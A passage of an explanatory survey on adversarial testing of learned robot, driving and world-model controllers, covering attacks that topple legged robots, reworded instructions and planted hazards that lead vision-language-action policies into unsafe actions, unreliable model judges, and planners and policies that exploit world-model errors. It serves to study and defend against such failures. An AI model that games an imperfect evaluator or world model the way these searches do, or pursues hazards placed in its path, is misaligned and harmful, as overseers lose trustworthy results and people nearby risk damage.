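The result is more worrying because the robot's ordinary estimation errors reach almost 3 degrees even on a flat floor and grow on rough or slippery ground. But to cause a failure, the errors and the commands would both have to follow harmful patterns at the same time. Shi and colleagues call this risk "non-negligible", but their search doesn't estimate its size.

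### Why a failed second attack is weak evidence

The researchers repaired the stronger controller by training it further in simulation. In each case, it had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious. A newly trained adversary then failed to topple the repaired controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. On the physical robot, the controller withstood the new attack while an operator also pushed the robot by hand.

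The robot also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost it with the original controller. These trials are better evidence of a general improvement because they did not involve the adversary. In simulation, the robot followed speed commands about as accurately as before, with the error changing by less than 0.01 metres per second across four terrains.

The failed attack is harder to interpret, because an adversary can fail for reasons unrelated to the controller. Shi and colleagues showed this when they trained five adversaries with different rewards.

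| Adversary's reward | Training rounds until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Without the rewards for tilting and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Without the reward for overloading joints | 720 | Yes |
| Without the penalty while the robot is up | 280 | No |
| Negative of the controller's own reward | 320 | No |

The last two adversaries had converged, so more training would probably not have helped them, but the other three found the weakness. A tester who had tried only one of the last two would have reported a failed attack, even though the robot can be made to fall.

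Rewarding the adversary with the negative of the controller's reward can favour a robot that staggers over one that falls. Suppose the controller loses one point for each time step of bad walking, and the adversary gains it. The adversary then gets 1,000 points from a robot that staggers for 1,000 steps, but only 50 from one that falls after 50. This reward suits a search for poor walking better than a search for falls. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses it against a simulated ANYmal. Removing the adversary's penalty while the robot is up probably causes the same problem, since a fall ends the episode and stops the adversary's rewards for shaking.

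Even with a good reward, each run finds one kind of attack. By changing the weights of the reward, the researchers got three different failures: a fall, a collision between the body and a front leg, and an overloaded knee motor. If one new adversary finds no failure, most other kinds of attack remain untested. The Go program that went through nine rounds of retraining also beat most of its earlier attackers but then lost to a new one.

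An adversary trained against one controller may be weak against another, so Oh and colleagues trained theirs against many saved versions of several controllers. They used it to test a safety filter, a program that checks each action against the worst disturbance it predicts and changes the action if the robot might become unsafe. With the filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 trials, but the filter predicts disturbances with the same network that generated them in the test, so it could predict each one exactly. An adversary newly trained against the filtered robot would be a harder test.

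### Humanoids and difficult ground

The main findings also hold for a two-legged robot. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) attacked controllers for the Unitree G1, using the smoothness penalty of Shi and colleagues. Their adversary could disturb the sensor readings, the map of the ground and the motors, but was penalized slightly for each step on which it did so. A controller trained with random disturbances succeeded in 94% of simulated episodes with further random disturbances, but in none with the adversary's disturbances, which were kept within the same limits.

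The penalty made the adversary selective. In one episode it left the robot alone on flat ground and attacked as the robot was about to climb some stairs. Such timing can help engineers see when the controller is vulnerable. The penalty also improved training. Controllers trained against an adversary that disturbed every step lost more of their performance in undisturbed conditions than those trained with random disturbances.

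Zhang and colleagues then tested each controller on the real robot, with 20 trials each on slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass. The controller trained against the selective adversary completed 90 of its 100 trials, and the one trained with random disturbances completed 64. These trials had no adversary, so they are stronger evidence of a practical benefit than the first controller's 96% success rate in simulation against the kind of attack it had trained on.

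Other searches change the ground instead of disturbing the robot. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025), in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, built each simulated terrain from eight bumps or hollows, described by 64 numbers in total. Their search sorts terrains by the mixture of problems they cause, such as stumbling, hard footfalls and drifting off course, and, like MADRID, keeps the hardest example of each type. It produced 930 terrains for the two-legged robot Cassie. One showed that the robot always veered to the same side on a narrow platform, but only at a particular width, which a tester with a few hand-made platforms could easily have missed.

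They also trained the controllers further on three sets of terrain and tested them on generated terrains that they had held back.

| Further training | Cassie: success | ANYmal: success |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made terrains only | 74% | 60% |
| Half hand-made, half hard random terrains | 88% | 88% |
| Half hand-made, half generated terrains | 96% | 91% |

Hard random terrains account for most of the gain, especially for ANYmal. The last group had an advantage in the test because it had trained on terrains from the same search, but it still did slightly better on new random terrains. The researchers acknowledge that some generated terrains may be unrealistic or impossible to cross.

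A language model can produce a wider range of terrain shapes than eight bumps allow. *FCTS* (Palghat Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs a controller 512 times on each of a set of test terrains and finds where the robot most often stops. It then gives a language model that location, the cause of the failure, the robot's tilt and a height map of the surroundings. The model writes one terrain that reproduces the failure, another that varies it and a third that combines the two. A tree search decides which saved version of the controller to train next.

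The resulting controller was tested on simulated routes through a scanned debris site, none of which were used in training. It completed 86% of medium-difficulty runs, compared with 28% for the best alternative, and 11% of the hardest runs, where every alternative stayed below 1%. Results were mixed at a second site, which had exposed beams and large gaps. On one route, the new method had a 10% completion rate, compared with 25% for an earlier method that gives the language model only overall performance. On the other route, the new method led by 28% to 24%.

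The comparison also favours the new method because the researchers chose among its saved controllers by testing them on the target site. Since the method adds both the failure descriptions and the tree search, the results don't show how much the descriptions contributed. The physical evidence so far is a demonstration in which a Boston Dynamics Spot crossed a pallet and a raised block and walked down stairs.

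## Robots that act on images and instructions

A push on a walking robot can be described by a few numbers with known limits. A vision-language-action model can also fail because of the objects on a table, the lighting or the wording of a request, and these are harder to search. Nobody can list every way of asking a robot to open a drawer, and there is no natural scale for how much two wordings differ. The adversary must also keep the task fair, because we learn nothing about the robot from a failure if the rewording changed the meaning of the request.

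Failure is also harder to detect. A sensor can detect whether a robot has fallen, but a person or another AI model may have to watch the recording to judge whether it has tidied a table. In simulation, a program can check where the objects ended up, so most searches for these models' failures run there.

### Rewording the request and editing the picture

Early work varied only the instruction. Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, used GPT-4o as the adversary. They gave it a picture of the scene and a short task label, such as "open drawer", and asked for instructions that would be hard to understand. GPT-4o wrote several sets of instructions, and they tested the robot policy on the most varied set in simulation. They then used the instructions the policy failed on as examples in the next prompt.

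The researchers tested a policy called 3D-Diffuser on two standard benchmarks. On CALVIN, its success rate fell from 90% with the original instructions to 53% with the adversary's. Rephrasing by GPT-4o, without a search, reduced it to 67%. On RLBench, the success rate fell from 79% to 3% before the adversary had received any feedback about failures. The researchers suggest that this policy had learned from instructions written to a template, so almost any natural wording was new to it. The 3% is therefore evidence of narrow training data more than of an effective search.

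The researchers relied on the picture and the prompt to keep the instructions feasible, and some of the new wordings arguably changed the task. For example, "slide the pink block to the left" became "Move the pink block to the left side of the table", which could require a longer movement. A robot that follows the new instruction might still be scored against the original one.

In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how changes in a robot's surroundings would make it fail, without running the robot. They took camera images from the start of ordinary episodes and had an image generator edit them, for instance to add a person or change the lighting. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, discarded edits that didn't match the request. The researchers then measured how far each remaining image was from familiar ones in the policy's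 internal representation, and flagged those beyond a threshold. Their predicted success rate was the share of images not flagged.

They set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flagged matched the policy's failure rate in ordinary conditions. One policy succeeded about 65% of the time, so the threshold had to flag about 35% of those images. If it then flagged 90% of the images edited to show a higher table, the predicted success rate would be 10%. On the real robot, raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres did cut success to about 10%, while a person standing close by made little difference.

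Across twelve changed conditions and more than 500 trials on real robots, the predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. That is accurate enough for deciding which conditions to test or collect data for first. Extra training data from the three conditions with the lowest predicted success raised the success rate in those conditions two- to sevenfold. But the tester still chooses the conditions, and a change that the camera can't show, such as a heavier object, would not change the prediction.

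### Placing a hazard in the robot's way

*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single object to the scene, such as something sharp or breakable, without changing the instruction. It first observes the policy performing the task normally, then places the object in a region where the arm moves or grasps, and adjusts the object's position based on the path the arm actually takes. The search stops when the robot performs the unsafe behavior the tester specified, or after ten rounds. The original task must remain possible, so the robot could still complete it without harm.

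The researchers defined three kinds of unsafe behaviour by timing: a single event, such as a collision; a harmful contact repeated too many times; and an event that becomes dangerous because of an earlier one. The harms included broken goods, misuse of dangerous items and damage to the robot. In simulation, the search produced single-event failures in more than 95% of attempts on average, repeated-contact failures in 89%, and those that depended on an earlier event in 66%.

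The results for the six models look different when the researchers reran the finished scenes.

| Policy | Unsafe during the search | Unsafe in a single rerun of the finished scene |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 65% | 46% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 91% | 71% |
| VLA-Adapter | 90% | 64% |
| VLA-Adapter-Pro | 92% | 70% |
| π0 | 93% | 58% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 59% |

The search gives a policy up to ten further chances to go wrong and stops at the first unsafe episode, which probably explains most of the gap. These policies behave partly at random, so a scene that led to harm once may not do so again. The fairest baseline is the rate of harm on a single try from the scene as first placed, before any shifting, which ranged from 39% for OpenVLA to 57% for π0.5. For π0.5, the ten rounds of adjustment raised the chance of harm on a fresh try by only about two points. Most of the danger came from the initial placement,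 and in a separate comparison on π0, placing the object at random worked less well.

Policies that completed more of the ordinary tasks did worse on this test. OpenVLA-OFT completes 97% of those tasks and OpenVLA 77%, but the search caused harm more often with OpenVLA-OFT. A policy that often fails to reach its target will also often fail to reach the hazard. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score, so the table doesn't rank the models by safety.

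Most of the unsafe episodes happened while the robot was performing the task or handling the right objects. In one group of scenes, however, all six policies went for the hazard instead of the object they were asked for, and almost none finished the task. Zhang and colleagues also tried π0 and π0.5 on real arms, in three tasks the arms normally completed more than 90% of the time. With hazards added, the two policies behaved unsafely in more than 80% of trials, with ten trials per task. These trials suggest that the simulator doesn't cause the problem, though people chose and placed the hazards.

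The researchers used the failures to train a monitor that reads π0's internal features and halts the arm when it predicts harm. With the monitor, unsafe episodes fell from 91% to 31% on tasks used to train it and from 98% to 47% on new tasks. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 4 and 10 points.

### Choosing the next test from earlier failures

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, gave their adversary no hazards. It could choose only which of seven everyday objects the robot had to pick up, where the object lay and which way it faced. After each simulated episode, a small statistical model learned from all the results so far which scenes were likely to fail, much as the failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues learned from a training log. One version of the method scores each candidate scene by

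$$\text{score} = \alpha\, p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\, d, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(0.85,\ \frac{i}{N}\right)$$

where p_fail is the predicted failure probability, d is the distance from the nearest scene already tested, scaled from 0 to 1, and i counts the episodes out of a budget of N.

Suppose one candidate scene has a predicted failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, and a second has a probability of 0.3 and a distance of 0.8. At episode 50 of 200, α is 0.25, so the candidates score 0.375 and 0.675, and the search runs the second, less familiar scene. By episode 170, α is 0.85 and the scores are 0.795 and 0.375, so the search runs the first, which is more likely to fail. The search therefore uses early episodes to train the model on scenes from across the whole table, and later ones to test scenes where the model predicts failure.

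The researchers compared this with random scenes and with a search for variety alone. They ran 200 scenes in each search and repeated each search ten times.

| Policy | Failures: random scenes | Failures: variety only | Failures: best guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 37% | 38% | 60% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 36% | 37% | 65% |
| π0 | 54% | 56% | 74% |
| OpenVLA | 95% | 96% | 98% |

Searching for variety barely helped, so the gain came from the predictions. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere and needed no search. For the other three policies, the guided search found at most 1.8 times as many failures as random testing. This gain is modest compared with those reported for rare failures, because a search has little room to improve on random testing when a policy already fails in a third of random scenes.

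Kanwal and colleagues describe GR00T's success rate as having dropped from 64.4% to 34.7%, although the policy itself had not changed. The 64.4% figure estimates how often it succeeds when objects lie at random positions on the table. The 34.7% figure depends on how extensively they searched for failures and would change with a different search budget.

The failures involved nearly all seven objects and were spread over most of the table. For GR00T, the area covered by failed episodes rose from 78% with random scenes to 83% with the guided search, so the search did not keep returning to one bad spot. The study doesn't sort the failures by cause, so a missed grasp, a dropped object and a reach for the wrong place all count as the same failure to lift the object. The tests covered only one task.

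*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) varies whole environments and, like MADRID in simulated football, keeps a collection of different failures. The search measures how different two environments are using the policy's internal representation. It also saves the episodes in which the policy succeeds, and further training on these made the three tested policies more robust.

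### Explaining a failure before building the next scene

Two crashes can get the same score but have different causes. One driving policy may detect a car too late, while another detects it but steers erratically. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that an adversary guided only by crashes can't distinguish these causes, so their system tries to explain a driving policy's failure and then builds new traffic scenes from the explanation.

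The system first looks for suspicious moments in a simulated drive by scoring each video frame with a weighted sum of three quantities, Γ, U and Δ. An explanation method highlights the parts of the image that most affected the policy's output, and Γ is the share of the highlighting that falls on things irrelevant to driving, such as the sky. U measures how much the steering, throttle and braking vary when the system runs the policy repeatedly on the same frame with added randomness. Δ is the change in the controls since the previous frame.

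A vision-language model then examines the frames around each high score, labels the driving "reasonable", "hesitant" or "unreasonable", and writes a diagnosis. A language model uses the diagnosis to plan a scene that should provoke the same mistake. It may change the road, the other vehicles and their timing, and the conditions. The system rejects scenes that are physically impossible or don't reproduce the failure, and retrains the policy on the rest.

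The scoring can miss a policy that drives steadily and confidently into danger, because such a policy produces low values of U and Δ. Only misplaced highlighting can draw attention to it.

In the examples Do and colleagues describe, the policies reacted late. One kept its throttle open and its steering almost straight as a car approached in the wrong lane, and braked fully only in the last frame. Another barely braked for a vehicle turning across its path, then swerved at the last moment. After retraining, both braked earlier.

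The study reports how often four retrained driving policies completed difficult scenes without an infraction, rather than how many failures each search found. It compares SPHINX with two generators that also use language models but don't inspect the policy. One policy is named MILE in the text but TCP in the results table, so it is unclear which name is correct.

| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
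|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| MILE or TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

Retraining on scenes from SPHINX, for example, cut DAVE-2's failure rate from 78% to 14%, while the better of the two other generators cut it to 42%. The test set pooled scenes from all three generators, so each retrained policy was tested partly on the kind of scene it had trained on, and the comparison depends on how many scenes came from each generator. One of the five types of test scene was a wrong-way driver, although the system's rules are supposed to exclude vehicles that drive against the traffic.

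Even if SPHINX beat its rivals in a fair comparison, that wouldn't show that its explanations were the reason, because SPHINX also differs from its rivals in other ways. Do and colleagues didn't test the same generator with the diagnoses removed or shuffled, which would help isolate their effect. They did check the highlighting on one sequence of 13 frames. Covering the highlighted regions changed the policy's steering, while covering the same number of random patches had almost no effect. This is good evidence that those regions influenced the steering in that sequence, but it doesn't test the written diagnosis, since a policy may depend on a region for reasons that the vision-language model has misunderstood.

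### When another model judges success

Outside simulation, researchers increasingly ask a vision-language model whether a robot has succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, mostly real robots. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so guessing scores 0.5.

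The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Judges did well when they could see the outcome from how an object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. None scored above 0.60 on such assembly tasks. Five judges were specially trained to detect robot failures, and all five scored below the general models they were built from, though two were only slightly below.

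The reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the best open-weight judge, often mentioned an ambiguity and then treated the outcome as a success. In one case, the model reported an apple inside an empty bowl. Longer reasoning did not fix this, since the model's wrong answers came with more reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by about two points. The cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

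These errors can badly distort a failure count. Let r be the true failure rate, a the share of failures that the judge recognises and b the share of successes it recognises. The failure rate it reports is

$$m = r a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

Suppose a judge correctly labels 77% of failures and 77% of successes. For a policy that fails in 1% of episodes, the judge's labels would give a failure rate of 24%, and only about 3% of the episodes it flagged would be real failures. A judge biased towards success might correctly label 60% of failures and 94% of successes, which gives the same balanced accuracy. For a policy that fails in half of its episodes, this judge's labels would give a failure rate of 33%.

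A high accuracy score can conceal a judge's bias towards labelling attempts as failures, as it did for the specialised judge RoboFAC-7B. On a balanced sample from its own source, RoboFAC-7B labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures. About 80% of the attempts in its original test set were failures, so the same bias gave it roughly 81% accuracy there. For a policy that fails 10% of the time, it would give a failure rate of 94%.

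A tester who knows a and b can solve the equation for the true rate:

$$r = \frac{m - (1-b)}{a + b - 1}$$

When a and b are both 0.77, the denominator is 0.54, so the correction nearly doubles any random error in m. For RoboFAC-7B the denominator is 0.067, which multiplies the error by 15. The correction also needs values of a and b that hold for the robot and task being tested, but Gemini's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 between sources. The tester therefore needs people to label a sample of the actual episodes.

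An adversarial search makes the problem worse, because a and b don't stay fixed. An adversary rewarded whenever the judge reports a failure can either make the robot fail or find camera views and objects that lead the judge to report a failure that didn't happen. It will use whichever is easier, so people should check the failures it returns. The simulated results for RedVLA and FATE-VLA avoid this problem because programs checked for failures using the simulator's state.

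### Failures that belong to the simulator

Building an accurate simulator for a robot that relies on cameras can take months. An adversarial search can take less work if it uses a world model, a learned substitute for the simulator, as Xu and colleagues did in *DreamTest*. But if the world model predicts a collision that wouldn't really occur, the search has found a fault in the world model, not the controller.

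Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, searched for such faults directly. Their adversary could choose only valid starting situations or opening actions, and it looked for those where a world model's forecast differed most from the ordinary simulator's result. In the main experiment, the task was to push a block to a goal, and the adversary could try 64 of 12,016 combinations of starting positions and goals.

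The researchers set a threshold for a severe forecasting error and counted how many searches found at least one. Their method found one in 55% of runs, a standard optimiser in 41% and random sampling in 11%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. These are success rates for searches, so they don't measure how often the world model goes wrong. The starting situations that the searches find may be valid but rare in practice.

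A search picks out extremes, so the researchers ran separate experiments to check whether the errors would recur. With fresh random seeds, the situations their method had selected had an average error of 1.31, only slightly higher than the 1.19 for the default start. The check on neighbouring situations was more convincing, with an average error of 1.25 around the worst cases, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 around more ordinary ones, so the faults occupied regions rather than isolated points. In some cases the predicted motion stalled, and in others the world model failed to predict that an agent would pass through an opening in a wall.

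Such faults can also serve as training data. In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to play Minecraft in ways that a video world model predicted badly, then trained the world model on the resulting play. This improved the model's predictions more than the same amount of extra training on ordinary play. But the policy needed a penalty for straying from human-like play. When the penalty was weak, the policy learned to swing the camera about, which produced large errors that were of little use for improving the model. The penalty plays a similar role to the likelihood term in adaptive stress testing.

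The clearest evidence of what a long search does inside a world model comes from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), which studied planners that search for actions leading to a goal. In each round, one common planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the world model rates best, and draws the next round's sequences from a distribution fitted to those 30. The researchers ran the resulting plan in the real simulator after every round.

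In a task called Wall, an agent has to move through a door between two rooms. The plan succeeded on 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the world model predicted throughout that the plans were getting better. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in its first 30 rounds.

A sequence of actions can get a good rating because it is good or because the world model overrates it. As the search continues, it finds more overrated sequences, and because it keeps those with the best ratings, they replace plans that work. The world model's own rating distinguished the two only about as well as chance. Limiting the actions to the range seen in training reduced the loss on Wall from 52% to 37% but made no difference in a task with a robot arm and a cube.

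The effect varied across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. Seven failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved, and the other six failed on 8% or less. On the Wall task, the researchers traced the faulty plans to training data in which the recorded positions did not match the images.

They also found a repair that uses a small extra network. The world models predict one new state for every five actions, and the network estimates the sum of those five actions from two successive predicted states. It estimates only the sum because different sequences can lead to the same place. For example, five steps of 1 and a single step of 5 followed by four pauses both end 5 units away. The planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to the estimate. On Wall, success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, with at most 3% more planning time.

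An adversary that searches a world model for a controller's failures faces the same selection effect in the opposite direction. It keeps the situations with the worst predicted outcomes, so a longer search will collect more situations whose danger the world model exaggerates. Running each candidate in a trusted simulator or on the robot, as Xu and colleagues did with their 50 simulator runs, removes these false failures. This check can't recover real failures that the world model wrongly predicts to be safe, because the search will rarely select them for checking.

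## Describing failures in formulas and rules

A long search can return thousands of counterexamples, each a list of numbers. Several methods condense them into a form people can understand, such as a formula, a rule, an alternative course of action or a picture. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which diagnoses AI agents on tasks such as computing a result and saving it to a file, sets a useful standard for such descriptions. It requires an explanation of a failure to identify the wrong or missing action, where it occurred, the condition that triggered it and a correction. A description of a group of failures must also cover that group and exclude similar errors outside it. Most descriptions of a controller's failures supply only some of these parts.

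### Formulas for the disturbances

Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for the trigger. Each candidate description φ is a formula in signal temporal logic about what the adversary does, and the search looks for the formula with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}\sim p(\mathbf{x}\mid\varphi)}\big[\,p(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}\text{ leads to failure}\}\,\big]$$

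The algorithm estimates this value by sampling disturbance trajectories that satisfy the formula but are otherwise random. It gives each trajectory a score equal to its likelihood if it ends in failure and zero otherwise, then averages the scores. A formula scores well if it nearly always leads to failure and requires few unusual disturbances.

The optimiser is genetic programming, which treats a formula as a tree with operators such as "always" and "and" at the branching points and simple comparisons at the leaves. It starts with 1,000 random formulas. Over 30 generations, it copies the best formulas, replaces random branches with new ones and moves branches from one formula to another.

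Scoring a formula this way requires many trajectories that satisfy it, and randomly drawn trajectories might almost never do so. The algorithm therefore works down the tree and turns the formula into limits on individual disturbances. To make "A or B" true, for example, it picks one to enforce and leaves the other free. It then draws disturbances from their usual distribution within those limits.

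Corso and Kochenderfer tested a simulated car turning left across the path of an oncoming car. In each step of 0.18 seconds, the oncoming car drove normally with probability 0.976. It could also speed up or slow down moderately, with probability 0.01 each, or do one of four rarer things, with probability 0.001 each: accelerate hard, brake hard, toggle its turn signal, or change whether it meant to turn. From one starting condition, the best formula was

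$$\Box_{[0,\,0.36]}\ a_{\text{maj}}$$

In words, the oncoming car accelerates hard for the first two steps (0.36 seconds). The car under test had started its turn based on the oncoming car's original speed, and the oncoming car reached it just as it was completing the turn.

| Oncoming car's starting speed | Learned description, in words | Episodes that ended in a collision | Average probability of a disturbance |
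|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | It accelerates hard for two steps | 97% | 0.78 |
| 20 m/s | It toggles its turn signal at the start | 99% | 0.82 |
| 29 m/s | It toggles its signal or brakes hard in the first two steps | 16% | 0.75 |

The formulas produced at least ten times as many failures as importance sampling that chose all seven disturbances equally often. The last column makes the failures look about equally likely, but it averages over all the steps of an episode, so one or two very rare events barely lower it. A better measure comes from multiplying how often the described disturbance occurs by how often it leads to a crash:

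$$P_{\text{fail}} \ \geq\ p(\varphi)\; P(\text{failure}\mid\varphi)$$

Toggling the signal in the first step has a probability of 0.001, so the car would crash in about one in 1,000 such encounters for this reason alone. Two steps of hard acceleration have a probability of 0.001², so that failure would occur about once in a million encounters. If the two starting conditions are equally common, an engineer should fix the response to turn signals first.

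The method also found a failure at a pedestrian crossing, where the formula fixed the pedestrian's acceleration at 0.019 m/s² in one direction and −0.026 m/s² in the other for the whole episode. This made the car crash every time. The formula describes little more than one particular walk at almost constant speed, although it has the form of a general statement. It doesn't explain why the car failed to stop for such an ordinary pedestrian.

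The turn-signal formula is easier to interpret because Corso and Kochenderfer knew how the car worked. The car's hand-written program used oncoming cars' turn signals to predict whether they would turn, so the car pulled out in front of one that signalled and then went straight. The same search could produce a similar formula for a learned controller, but engineers would have no hand-written program to check for the reason.

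### Rules from groups of states

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) describes STARLA, a testing method that derives its rules from the states a learned controller passes through. The tested controllers predict the future reward of each possible action, called its Q-value, and take the action with the highest Q-value. STARLA groups states by dividing each Q-value by a number d, which sets how coarse the groups are, and rounding the result up. Two states belong to the same group if their rounded numbers match for every action. For example, suppose d is 1 and a controller's Q-values for "left" and "right" are 14.2 and 13.7 in one state, and 14.9 and 13.1 in another. Both pairs round up to 15 and 14, so the states belong to the same group. The grouping depends on the controller's Q-values, not on how similar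 the states look to a person.

The choice of d strongly affects how well the groups predict failure. For one of the two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers trained a model to use the groups in an episode to predict whether the episode would end in failure. With d at 0.005 there were 195,073 groups, and the model was right 63% of the time, about what it would have scored by always predicting success. It was right 97% of the time with 1,035 groups and 77% with only four.

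STARLA guides a genetic search with these predictions and two other warning signs, a low total reward and a small gap between the controller's top-ranked action and the next. To create new episodes, it cuts two existing ones at states in the same group and joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. Sometimes it also changes a state slightly, for example by tilting the pole, and runs the controller from there.

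For the cart, a failure meant leaving the track. In the other task, a car in a valley had to climb the hill on its right, and a failure meant going over the hill on its left. The researchers compared STARLA with random testing on the same number of episodes. They did this twice for each task, once counting the random episodes that start STARLA's search toward its total and once leaving them out.

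| Task | Episodes | Failures: random testing | Failures: STARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, starting episodes free | 5,441 | 1,789 | 2,367 |
| Cart and pole, starting episodes counted | 6,941 | 2,291 | 2,861 |
| Car in a valley, starting episodes free | 2,948 | 390 | 466 |
| Car in a valley, starting episodes counted | 4,448 | 591 | 657 |

The gains range from 11% to 32%. The cart's controller already failed in a third of random episodes, so these results provide little evidence about rare failures. The comparison also favours STARLA slightly. When the controller chose a different action from the one in a joined episode, the researchers gave it the state from that episode instead of the simulator's, and kept the episode if the controller then acted as expected. They argue that the two states were usually similar and that real sensors are noisy too, but random testing did not include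 this substitution.

They trained decision trees to describe the failures. A decision tree classifies an episode through a series of yes-or-no questions about which groups of states it contains. For the cart, a typical tree found 98.9% of the failures, and 98.75% of the episodes it labelled as failures were failures. For the car, the figures were 93% and 96.25%.

Under one rule for the cart, an episode fails if it includes states from groups 12 and 23 but none from group 5. The researchers interpreted the rule by looking at typical states in each group. In groups 12 and 23, the cart is near the right-hand edge of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. In group 5, the cart is also right of centre, but it has more room and the pole is more upright, so the controller can still recover.

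The rule is accurate largely because it describes the last moments before the failure. Zolfagharian and colleagues explain that with the pole leaning so far, the controller "has no choice" but to push the cart to the right, which takes it over the edge. The same would be true of any controller trying to keep the pole up, so the rule mostly describes the physics of the cart and pole. It doesn't identify the earlier mistake that put the cart in that position.

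The deeper cause may be the reward. The controller earned one point for every step with the pole upright, and an episode ended if the pole fell or the cart left the track. Leaving the track lowered the reward no more than dropping the pole did, although the tests counted only leaving the track as a failure. If pushing right kept the pole up for a few more steps, training had rewarded the controller for doing so.

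### When a rule describes the search

A rule can also be accurate because it reflects how the tester collected the failures, since some searches favour particular regions by design. For example, the method in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tests the boundary of the input range first unless the tester chooses another region.

Suppose a controller fails in 10% of episodes wherever they start, and the edge makes up 20% of the range of starting conditions. A search runs 1,000 episodes, 900 of them from the edge, and finds 100 failures, 90 of them from the edge. The tester then adds 100 successful episodes from random runs, of which 20 started at the edge. The rule "episodes that start at the edge fail" classifies 170 of these 200 episodes (85%) correctly, even though starting at the edge doesn't make this controller more likely to fail.

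STARLA's decision trees learned from failures found by the genetic search and successes from random runs, so some of their accuracy may come from telling search episodes from random ones. The search also joins old episodes into new ones that share long stretches, so a tree may have been tested on near copies of its training examples. Xu and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by counting only new failures. Testers can reduce the first bias by comparing failures with successful episodes from the same search. This would also come closer to meeting the requirement in *ProbeAgent* that a description exclude similar cases outside the group.

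### What the controller could have done instead

A tester can locate a mistake by working back from the failure to find a different action that would have prevented it. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) automates this with an algorithm that takes the last few actions before a failure and looks for a similar sequence that avoids it, called a counterfactual sequence. Some earlier methods offered only alternative states, which can be useless as advice. For example, knowing that a car would have avoided a crash had it been in the left lane doesn't help if another vehicle was blocking that lane.

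Every sequence must avoid the failure when the algorithm reruns the episode with everything else unchanged. A genetic algorithm then looks for sequences that do well on four measures:

- how far the new actions are from the old ones;
- how many actions change;
- how recent the changes are, since people find it more natural to imagine changing recent events;
- how often the new sequence still works when chance events turn out differently.

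These aims conflict. Braking much earlier may be safer but changes more of the episode, so the algorithm returns several sequences with different trade-offs.

The researchers collected 247 crashes by a learned controller in a simulated highway task and let ACTER change any of the last five actions before each crash. It avoided 89% of the crashes, typically by changing one or two actions. The best of five simpler methods avoided 53%, but those methods could change only one action. When other cars behaved differently, ACTER's sequences still avoided the crash in 85% of cases. In a second task, growing a tomato plant, ACTER found a sequence that saved the plant in all 62 failures, but its sequences scored 0.0 for working in other weather, as did those of every other method that found any.

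A counterfactual sequence shows which action to change, when to change it, and what to do instead. It doesn't explain why the controller chose the original action, because the algorithm edits the list of actions the controller took and reruns only the environment. But it can help separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. The 11% of crashes for which ACTER found no alternative may have been unavoidable by that point, or the search may have missed a solution. A similar search could find the last moment at which a different push would have kept the cart on the track.

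Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether such sequences help people. They recruited 60 people online and showed each ten highway crashes with explanations. Half saw the counterfactual sequence, and the others saw only which action could have been changed. Everyone then watched nine new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how.

| Result | Saw the counterfactual sequence | Saw only which action to change |
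|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The counterfactual sequences made no significant difference to either task. But people who saw them rated their explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the controller. These differences could be due to chance, because the researchers compared eight ratings and none of the differences would survive a strict correction for multiple tests. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation helped. Engineers who know the system might learn more than these participants did. Still, the study doesn't support the idea that showing people how to avoid a failure helps them understand the controller better.

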